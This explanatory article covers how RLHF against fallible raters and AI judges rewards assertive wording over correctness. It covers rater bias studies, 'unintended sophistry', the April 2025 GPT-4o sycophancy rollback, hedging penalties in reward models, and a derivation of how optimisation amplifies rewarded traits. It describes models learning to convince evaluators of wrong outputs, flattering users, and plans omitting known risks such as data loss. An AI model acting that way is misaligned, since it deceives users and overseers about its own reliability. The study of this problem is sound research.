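# Training AI against fallible evaluators: when outputs become more convincing but not more correct, and what that means for risk disclosure in proposed plans

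## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good outputs, such as helpful answers or faithful summaries, but cannot write a formula for what makes them good. People compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

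Human raters make mistakes, some of them predictable. For example, they tend to find fewer errors in confidently written text. A system trained on their approval can therefore gain approval by being right more often or by making its errors more convincing. Convincing errors matter especially when the output is a plan that nobody has carried out yet, because the rater may know little about the plan's dangers beyond what is written in it.

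The evaluator is the person or model whose judgment is used to train or select an AI system. The policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can score. They therefore asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, covering less than 1% of what the system did. They then trained a network to predict people's answers and used it to score everything else. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training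 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced the procedure that later work treats as standard and used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

### Collecting judgments

Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that people had written, so that it would respond to requests at all. About 40 contractors, chosen for doing well on a screening test, then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Rankings are more common than scores partly because people give them more reliably. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that labelers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number.

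The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Even Ziegler and colleagues, when picking the best of four texts for their own study, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Part of this disagreement is random error. Christiano and colleagues modelled human error as purely random, assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors weaken the signal, but over many comparisons they do not favour one kind of output.

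*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) points out that annotators look for shortcuts, so they rely more on surface properties such as fluency than on factual accuracy, which takes effort to check. Ziegler and colleagues may have seen the effect of one such shortcut. Their summarisation models became what they called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but some labelers also used it as a quick test of accuracy. The labelers preferred these summaries even to reference summaries that people had written.

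The question put to the rater can introduce error too. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen. If all the answers shown are wrong, the comparison records which wrong answer the rater liked best. Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

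Human raters still do some of this work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* (2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Developers also use AI judges, but according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. AI judges cost less than human raters, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on their preferences may pick up their biases.

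### Fitting a reward model

The comparisons cover only a sliver of what the policy will write, so developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Training adjusts the numbers until their differences match the raters' choices, according to the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. If one answer scores one point higher, they are expected to choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way, converting the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

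The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this step as inferring a hidden reward from noisy and varied preferences. The procedure recovers whatever best explains the raters' choices, including any shortcuts they took. If raters favour a confident tone, a reward model that rewards that tone has fitted its data correctly, and a more accurate model would only reproduce the preference more faithfully.

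The reward model adds errors of its own. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This removes one approximation but does not correct the raters' errors.

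### Optimising the policy

In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the answers during this step. Because the algorithm uses the scores even when they are wrong, any kind of answer that the reward model overrates will tend to become more common.

Developers restrain this process with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, because the reward model learned from earlier outputs and its scores become less reliable as new outputs stop resembling them. Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training. When Ziegler and colleagues did this on one summarisation task, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained without the new comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes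 production systems as repeating the whole cycle with new preference data and new reward models. New comparisons can correct a reward model that no longer matches the raters' opinions, but any errors in those opinions remain.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to use the same raters for both training and the final evaluation, because doing so shows that the policy has fitted the raters' judgments but does not show whether those judgments capture what the developers care about.

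### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give this problem a notation. They separate three rewards, each a function that assigns a number to an output:

- **R\*** is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale.
- **R-human** is the verdict of the people who evaluate the system in practice, usually individuals working against the clock.
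- **R-train** is the cheap automatic stand-in for R-human that the training algorithm maximises. In the standard recipe it is the reward model.

R-train can differ from R-human because the reward model is imperfect, and R-human can differ from R\* because people make mistakes. If a policy exploits a quirk found only in the reward model, it may produce plainly bad text that people can reject. If the reward model learned the quirk from its raters, people are likely to accept the bad output too. Wen and colleagues call this outcome unintended sophistry, in which the model gets better at convincing evaluators of wrong outputs although its developers never aimed for that. It is harder to produce than ordinary exploitation of a reward model because the policy never observes R-human during training and has to learn something from R-train that also works on people. Their experiment tested whether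 this happens and found that approval rose while correctness barely changed.

The two rewards can diverge in a deployed product, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that users who tried the new version seemed to like it and that offline tests generally looked good, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. The company's early assessment was that the clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The favourable user trial measured R-human, while OpenAI's written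 specification for its models, a rough statement of R\*, explicitly discouraged the behaviour.

### Measuring the evaluator

Four quantities describe what has changed when evaluators approve more outputs. Correctness is whether an output is right by a standard more reliable than the evaluator, such as a full test suite for a program or a panel of untimed experts. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator accepts. The false-approval rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that the evaluator accepts. False trust is the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong.

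It is easy to confuse false trust with the false-approval rate, because both start from the same count of wrong outputs that got through. They divide that count by different totals. Take an evaluator who judges 100 outputs, half of them correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false-approval rate is 20 out of 50 wrong outputs, or 40%. False trust is 20 out of 60 accepted outputs, or 33%. If an evaluator with the same habits judged 100 outputs of which 90 were correct, the false-approval rate would still be 40%, but only 4 of the 76 accepted outputs would be wrong, so false trust would fall to about 5%. The false-approval rate describes how the evaluator responds to wrong outputs, while false trust also depends on how many wrong outputs there are.

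False trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) can fall even while the false-approval rate (the share of wrong answers that are accepted) rises. The term false trust comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, in which high-school graduates judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of answers, with false trust of 47.3%. Participants who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 66.0%, with false trust of 43.9%. These figures imply that the false-approval rate rose from about 54% to about 58%. False trust fell only because acceptance of correct answers rose more, from 61% to 75%. The differences are small, with 25 participants in each condition, but they show why a study has to specify which rate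 it reports.

Wen and colleagues report the false-approval rate, which they call the false positive rate. They compute it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison covers the same questions.

An identity ties approval to its parts. If *c* is the share of outputs that are correct, then

approval = c × (approval rate of correct outputs) + (1 − c) × (false-approval rate).

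In the table above, c is 0.5, the evaluator accepts correct outputs at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at 0.4, and approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. Now let training make the wrong outputs more convincing, so that the evaluator accepts them at a rate of 0.6, and leave everything else alone. Approval climbs to 0.70 and not one more output is correct. Other changes would have produced the same 0.70:

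| | Share correct | Approval of correct outputs | False-approval rate | Approval | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 43% |
| More outputs are correct | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 14% |
| Evaluator accepts every correct output | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 29% |

A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell these cases apart, even though accepted outputs are wrong three times as often in one as in another. To distinguish them, the developer needs a measure of correctness that does not come from the evaluator.

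### Risk disclosure in a plan

Evaluators can also judge a plan, which proposes steps that someone, or the AI system itself, will carry out after approval. A risk disclosure is a statement in the plan of what could go wrong, how likely it is, or what the planner does not know.

A migration, which changes the layout of a company's database, is an everyday example. Microsoft's *Managing Migrations*, a guide to a tool that generates the instructions for such changes, describes what happens when a programmer renames the field "Name" to "FullName". The tool generally cannot distinguish a renaming from a deletion followed by an addition, so it writes instructions to delete the old column and create a new one. Running them unchanged erases every customer's name, though the tool does warn that an operation might destroy data.

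Imagine that an AI system has used this tool, received the warning, and submits a plan for approval. One version of the plan reads: "Update the customer table to the new layout, then restart the service." Another version has the same steps and adds: "The update deletes the existing name column, so we will lose the names unless we copy them first. I have not checked whether last night's backup finished." In the added sentences, the AI discloses a danger and a gap in its own knowledge.

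The shorter version is an omission because it leaves out a risk that the planner has information about. If the tool had given no warning and the system had no other sign of the danger, the same text would reflect ignorance instead. Another plan needs no warning about the deletion because it replaces the generated instructions with a proper rename command and keeps the names. An evaluator who reads only a summary of the steps may be unable to tell this safe plan from the one that hides the loss, since neither mentions any danger to the data.

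## How assertive wording changes what raters mark as wrong

Hosking and colleagues examined raters' reliance on surface properties in two studies. In the first, they compared the errors people noticed with the overall scores people gave. In the second, they changed the tone of the texts and counted the errors people then missed.

### What an overall score captures

The first study used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked yes or no for each of ten types of error in each text, including factual errors, inconsistencies with the request, refusals, repetition and irrelevant material. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. With quality checks, the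 researchers collected 4,440 annotations.

They then used a Lasso regression to predict a text's overall score from its errors. Lasso gives unhelpful predictors a weight of zero, and each remaining weight estimates how far the score drops when that error is present. Six of the ten error types kept a weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. The error types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the study provides little evidence about how raters treat them.

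Raters may care less about factual errors than about refusals, or they may not notice the errors. The regression cannot separate these explanations, because its record of factual errors came from other crowdworkers, who also missed many of them. Those crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they still agreed with one another less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Either way, a reward model that learns from such scores gets only a weak signal against factual errors.

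The researchers also planted some mismatched texts, which a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the text shown beside them more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked the mismatched texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong, even though answering a different request does not make a statement false and their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression of a text affects their answers to specific questions. If so, a good first impression might lead raters to miss real errors.

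### Changing the tone

The second study tested this with 1,500 new texts on the same kinds of request. Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, replaced the reference texts. Each model wrote some texts with no added instruction and others under one of four instructions that raters did not see. The four instructions were to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, as if for a child, and to use complex language, as if from an expert. Separate groups marked errors and gave overall scores as before, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each text was. This produced 7,200 annotations.

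Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many errors its texts contain. The three researchers therefore checked 300 texts for each error type themselves and used their own marks as the expert standard. The table shows the share of texts that the researchers and the raters each marked as containing an error, excluding texts in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
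|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Raters found too few errors in every type of text, especially assertive text. The researchers found errors eleven times as often as the raters did in assertive text, about five times as often in text written without an instruction, and less than twice as often in cautious text.

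These figures give a rough false-approval rate if a rater who marks no factual error counts as accepting the text. Raters accepted at least 91% of the factually wrong assertive texts, 79% of the wrong texts written without an instruction, and 43% of the wrong cautious ones. The true rates could be higher, because raters may have marked errors in some correct texts.

Cautious wording had the opposite effect. Raters marked more errors in cautious texts than in texts written without an instruction (7.1% against 4.3%), although the researchers counted fewer factual errors in them (12.5% against 20.3%). The researchers noticed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters found the assertive texts the most accurate of the three kinds and the cautious texts the least, but the order was reversed in the researchers' counts.

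Assertive wording also led raters to overlook repetition. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. In texts written without an instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge, so ignorance of the subject cannot explain why raters missed it. The result fits the idea that a first impression influenced their judgment. Complex language also led raters to overlook repetition, but it made little difference to how many factual errors they marked.

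Assertive texts also tended to get better overall scores. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with rated assertiveness and 0.53 with rated complexity, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since a confident tone may raise scores or good answers may strike people as more assertive. Raters also scored assertiveness under the label "Persuasiveness", in answer to a question about how assertive and persuasive each response was. People may well call an answer persuasive because it is good, so the two ratings could be correlated even if tone had no effect on quality scores.

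The instructions offer somewhat better evidence about the direction of causation, because the researchers, not the raters, decided which texts would be assertive. Texts written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. But the instructions changed more than the tone. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model under the cautious instruction said it did not know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Raters would have had good reason to score that answer low.

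### Limits of the experiment

The experts who set the standard for marking errors knew the hypothesis. Nobody can mark errors in a text without noticing its tone, and a researcher who expects to find mistakes in confident text may search it harder. Hosking and colleagues concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

Their sample was also small, with 300 texts spread across five conditions, or about 60 each. The percentages are consistent with 12 factually wrong texts out of 59 with no instruction, 6 out of 48 cautious texts and 14 out of 57 assertive ones. Even if cautious and assertive texts were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The evidence that cautious texts really contained fewer errors is therefore weak.

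The evidence that tone biased the raters is stronger. They marked factual errors more than three times as often in cautious text as in assertive text. If the raters were right, the assertive text would contain less than a third as many errors as the cautious text. The researchers instead found more errors in the assertive text, and small samples or a moderate bias in their own count would not easily explain that difference.

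Refusals also complicate the comparison. They rose from 3.5% of texts without an instruction to 24% with the cautious instruction, and the researchers excluded them because raters find it harder to judge errors in a refusal. If the models refused mainly on difficult topics, the remaining cautious texts covered easier ones and would contain fewer errors. This could explain part of the researchers' low error count for cautious text, but not why raters marked more errors in it. The researchers report that including the refusals does not significantly change their conclusions.

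The study's weakest claim is that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality, and Hosking and colleagues call their evidence for it preliminary. They found that texts from Llama 2 13B, which had gone through RLHF, were more assertive than texts of similar rated quality from Cohere's Command 52B, which had been fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. However, the two models also differ in size, maker and training data, and both learned from human preferences. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which made the less assertive model. Isolating the effect of RLHF requires comparing the same model before and after training, as Wen and colleagues later did. Command's similar scores do show that a text can earn good ratings without being as assertive as Llama 2's.

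### Whether confidence is evidence

Raters who trust confident text are not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who knows a subject often speaks about it with more confidence than someone who does not, so tone can be a sensible guide when checking is expensive. How good a guide it is depends on how often wrong answers carry a given wording compared with correct ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an answer is wrong, given its wording = odds before seeing the wording × P(wording | wrong) / P(wording | correct).

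If wrong and correct answers sound confident equally often, the final fraction is 1 and raters can't infer anything about accuracy from a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues set the tone with a hidden instruction, which would have weakened any natural link between confidence and knowledge. Tone might be more informative when a model writes without such an instruction.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) collected the figures needed for this calculation from five models that anyone can download. They posed 142 factual questions both in full and with essential information missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, using phrases such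 as "I think", and 11.1% of their correct ones.

Around 44% of all the answers were wrong, with rates of 64% among hedged answers and 40% among unhedged ones. The fraction in Bayes' rule is 24.7/11.1, or about 2.2, for a hedged answer and 75.3/88.9, or about 0.85, for an unhedged one.

Evaluators therefore have good reason to trust these models' hedged answers less, but the absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, since three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge either. Sadi and colleagues also report how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones. When one wrong and one correct answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the less certain wording 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

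Missing information did not make the models' wording much more cautious. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the gap or said what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their attempts at incomplete questions. The experimenters told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so wording could be more informative under other instructions.

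Requiring models to express their confidence does not solve the problem. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models attach an expression of certainty or uncertainty to their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure". Two versions of Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate whatever expression they used. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 36% and 38% of those from the two Llama models. Error rates for strongly worded answers were higher in each of the other four languages tested.

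Even when a model's answer is wrong, its wording could still accurately reflect how certain the model is. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, tested this with political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. They had a GPT-4 model assess the statements, then compared the assertiveness of its explanations with its internal certainty, an estimate of the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. The two were only weakly related. When internal certainty was low, the explanations were much more assertive than that certainty warranted.

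Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found a similar mismatch across 16 models and 10 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, they generated 20 more answers to the same question and measured how consistently those answers supported the claim. Another language model scored how decisively the original answer stated it, from 0 to 1. A response's faithfulness score is

F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all its claims.

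Suppose an answer makes two claims with complete decisiveness, a value of 1. The repeated answers support the first claim with a consistency of 0.9 and the second with 0.4. The gaps between decisiveness and consistency are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35, so the answer scores 0.65. Stating the second claim more tentatively would raise the score without changing the content.

The models generally did badly on this measure, and simply telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its confidence before wording its answer improved faithfulness by up to 61%, so models can convey more about their uncertainty than they usually do. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times.

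The objection that confidence is evidence therefore holds better for hedges than for confident statements. It also assumes that the link between tone and accuracy stays constant. If training rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, that tone becomes more common in wrong answers and loses whatever value it had as evidence.

### How people respond to hedges

People use wording to decide whether to rely on an AI system's answer, even when they cannot see the answer. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the first words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

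People relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Hedges generally made people more careful, though less so in Japanese, where hedging is more common in ordinary speech. People relied even more on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is" than on emphatic ones. A system can therefore gain trust just by leaving out hedges, without claiming certainty.

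Multiplying the rate at which people rely on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that were wrong gives a rough measure of risk. For GPT-4o in English, people would rely on 66% of such answers and 11% would be wrong, so about 7% would be both wrong and trusted. For the smaller Llama model in Japanese, the figure is 55%. The calculation assumes people trust wrong and correct answers equally, which is plausible for questions they cannot answer themselves.

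Hedging can also reduce false approval directly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read exchanges from a puzzle task in which a "worker" responded to a "helper's" instruction to place a piece. Participants accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the worker's message was generic, 57.1% when it described the move in more detail, and 36.4% when it was hedged. Participants who could see the board accepted 30.1%.

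Hedging made participants better at telling correct moves from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of everything. In a further version that based hedges on a measured uncertainty threshold, participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, but their ability to tell the moves apart did not improve in the same way. Hedges seem to help most when they appear in the right places.

Wording may lose its influence when people can easily check an answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a team from Seoul National University and other institutions asked nine people to mark answers as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer beside each one. Accuracy was 87.3% for the three people who marked plain versions, 87.3% for the three who marked emphatic versions and 87.0% for the three who marked hedged versions.

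This result is consistent with the findings of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters had to look facts up themselves. Raters who can compare an output with a reference answer do not need tone as a clue. Someone assessing a new plan usually has no reference answer.

### AI judges and reward models

The AI judges in the same research also had the reference answers, but most still marked down hedged answers. The researchers took answers to trivia and search questions, added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently", and checked that the content stayed the same. The table shows how often five AI judges accepted each version of 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

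| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The judges generally accepted plain answers most often and emphatic ones slightly less often, so they were not simply rewarding expressed certainty. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Llama 3 8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 13% when they were hedged. A model judged by Llama 3 8B would gain approval by removing its hedges, whether its answers were right or wrong.

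The penalty for hedging can outweigh a real difference in ability. In a comparison without reference answers, Llama 3 70B chose a stronger model's outputs over a weaker model's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's outputs, it chose them only 22.8% of the time. Larger judges tended to be less affected by hedging, and all five judges tested have since been superseded, so these exact figures may not apply to current systems.

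Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found a similar penalty in simulated job interviews. They wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions, keeping the content the same. Seven AI judges scored the answers on a five-point scale and then made hiring recommendations. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Every judge favoured the confident style, and the judges rejected hedging candidates more often. Such a penalty can be unfair as well as uninformative. The researchers cite evidence that women hedge more than men with the same expertise, which suggests that some hedging is a habit of speech rather than a sign of doubt.

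Reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, most near the top of a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and compared the scores. A good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer.

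All five reward models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A system that cannot find the right answer therefore gets more reward from these models for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one.

Part of this bias is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between the models' internal activity on hedged and direct answers, then subtracted it before each model computed its score. This reduced the penalty in all five models. The models now preferred direct wording on questions where they could already identify the correct answer, and hedged wording where they could not. The correction left overall performance on a standard test largely intact.

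Developers can also create the bias as a side effect of scoring rules they chose for other reasons. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes the written criteria used to score answers during reinforcement learning. Some discourage flattery and self-promotion, and others favour clear, single answers. The report acknowledges that the rules also prohibit disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", so the scoring may favour responses that "appear confident and assertive" even when the question is ambiguous. It warns that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result.

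Other judges can push a model toward hedging instead. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on an AI judge's preferences. On three tests for claims about things that are not in the picture, the share of responses containing a hedge rose from 79% to 98%, from 77% to 100%, and from 11% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the model learned the judge's preference for phrases such as "appears to be".

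## How optimisation turns a rating bias into a change in behaviour

When a reward model has the same bias towards assertive answers as its raters, those answers tend to score above average. Optimisation then makes them more common, along with any other traits they share. For the standard form of RLHF, an exact rule describes how fast this happens.

### From scores to probabilities

The penalty for leaving the starting policy is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new policy's outputs. The best policy maximises

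average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The number β measures how strong the optimisation is. When β is near zero, the penalty dominates and the policy barely changes. As β grows, the policy moves further towards high-scoring outputs.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from output b to output a cannot improve the total. The move gains r(a) − r(b) in reward. It costs 1/β times the difference between log(new probability / starting probability) for a and for b. Gain and cost must balance for every pair of outputs, which gives

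new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 5 and one output scores 0.1 more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. An output that the starting policy never produces keeps a probability of zero.

Now take any trait T that can be measured in an output, such as its assertiveness, its length or whether it is correct. The covariance of T and the reward is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to score above average, negative if they tend to score below average, and zero if there is no linear relationship. As β increases,

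rate of change of the average of T = covariance of T and r under the current policy.

The average of T is the sum of starting probability × exp(βr) × T, divided by the sum of starting probability × exp(βr). Its derivative with respect to β is the average of T × r minus the average of T times the average of r, which is the covariance of T and r. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and build their analysis on it.

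The rule applies even if nobody meant to reward the trait or has a name for it, but the trait must vary between answers. If a model words all its answers to a question equally assertively, the algorithm cannot use their scores to select for assertiveness.

The trait can also be the reward itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall as β rises. If the reward matches the evaluators' approval, approval should therefore rise whether or not the outputs get better.

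### Two evaluators

Suppose a model's answer to a question can be correct or wrong and assertive or hedged, with all four combinations equally likely. For simplicity, let the reward be the chance that the evaluator approves the answer. Evaluator A can partly tell whether an answer is correct but also likes an assertive tone. Evaluator B responds only to tone. The table shows the results when β is 5.

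| Answer | A's approval | exp(5 × A's approval) | Probability after training on A | B's approval | Probability after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, assertive | 0.80 | 54.6 | 47.4% | 0.75 | 38.9% |
| Correct, hedged | 0.60 | 20.1 | 17.4% | 0.50 | 11.1% |
| Wrong, assertive | 0.70 | 33.1 | 28.7% | 0.75 | 38.9% |
| Wrong, hedged | 0.40 | 7.4 | 6.4% | 0.50 | 11.1% |

All four answers started with a probability of 25%, so each answer's new probability under A is its number in the third column divided by the column's sum, 115.2. Adding up the rows gives the following changes.

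| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Assertive answers | 50% | 76% | 50% | 78% |
| Approval rate | 62.5% | 71% | 62.5% | 69% |
| False-approval rate | 55% | 65% | 62.5% | 69% |
| False trust | 44% | 32% | 50% | 50% |

The covariance of assertiveness and reward starts at 0.0625 for both evaluators. The covariance of correctness and reward starts at 0.0375 for A and is zero for B, so training makes the model more accurate only under A. Approval still rises almost as much under B as under A.

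After training, evaluator A accepts a larger share of wrong answers, although A judges answers the same way as before. Wrong answers were evenly split between assertive and hedged at the start, but assertive ones are now four and a half times as common as hedged ones, which makes wrong answers harder to catch. False trust still falls because there are fewer wrong answers overall.

### When correctness improves

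Correctness improves under A because A can partly see it. Since correctness and approval are both yes-or-no matters, their covariance has a simple form. If *c* is the share of outputs that are correct,

covariance of correctness and approval = c × (1 − c) × (approval rate of correct outputs − false-approval rate).

For A, the difference in the last bracket starts at 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. For B it is zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition in *Rate or Fate?* for a different training algorithm, in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Correctness rises if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, stays the same if it accepts both equally often, and falls if it accepts wrong answers more often. They tested this by adding artificial grading errors while training a small model to write Python programs, and accuracy changed direction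 where they predicted.

In their analysis, an unreliable checker slows learning but does not change its end result, as long as the difference stays positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides some support for this in three families of models, using naturally imperfect test suites that let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any family, and in one they became slightly rarer.

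The conclusion depends on the difference staying positive, but optimisation can shrink it or make it negative. Under evaluator A, it falls from 15 percentage points to 10, because the surviving wrong answers are the more convincing ones. A hypothetical evaluator C approves 70% of correct answers if they are assertive and 60% if they are hedged, but 75% of wrong answers if they are assertive and 30% if they are hedged. At the start, C approves 65% of correct answers and 52.5% of wrong ones, so testing it on the starting model's outputs would make it look useful. But under optimisation, correctness rises only from 50% to 54% when β is 3, then falls to 45% when β is 10 and 29% when β is 20, as the policy concentrates on the assertive wrong answers that C approves most often.

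Training can change correctness even when the ratings don't depend on it, if correctness is correlated with tone in the starting policy. Suppose 60% of the correct answers are hedged and 60% of the wrong ones are assertive. Training on evaluator B, who still judges only tone, then lowers correctness from 50% to 44%. If correct answers were assertive more often than wrong ones, the same training would raise correctness.

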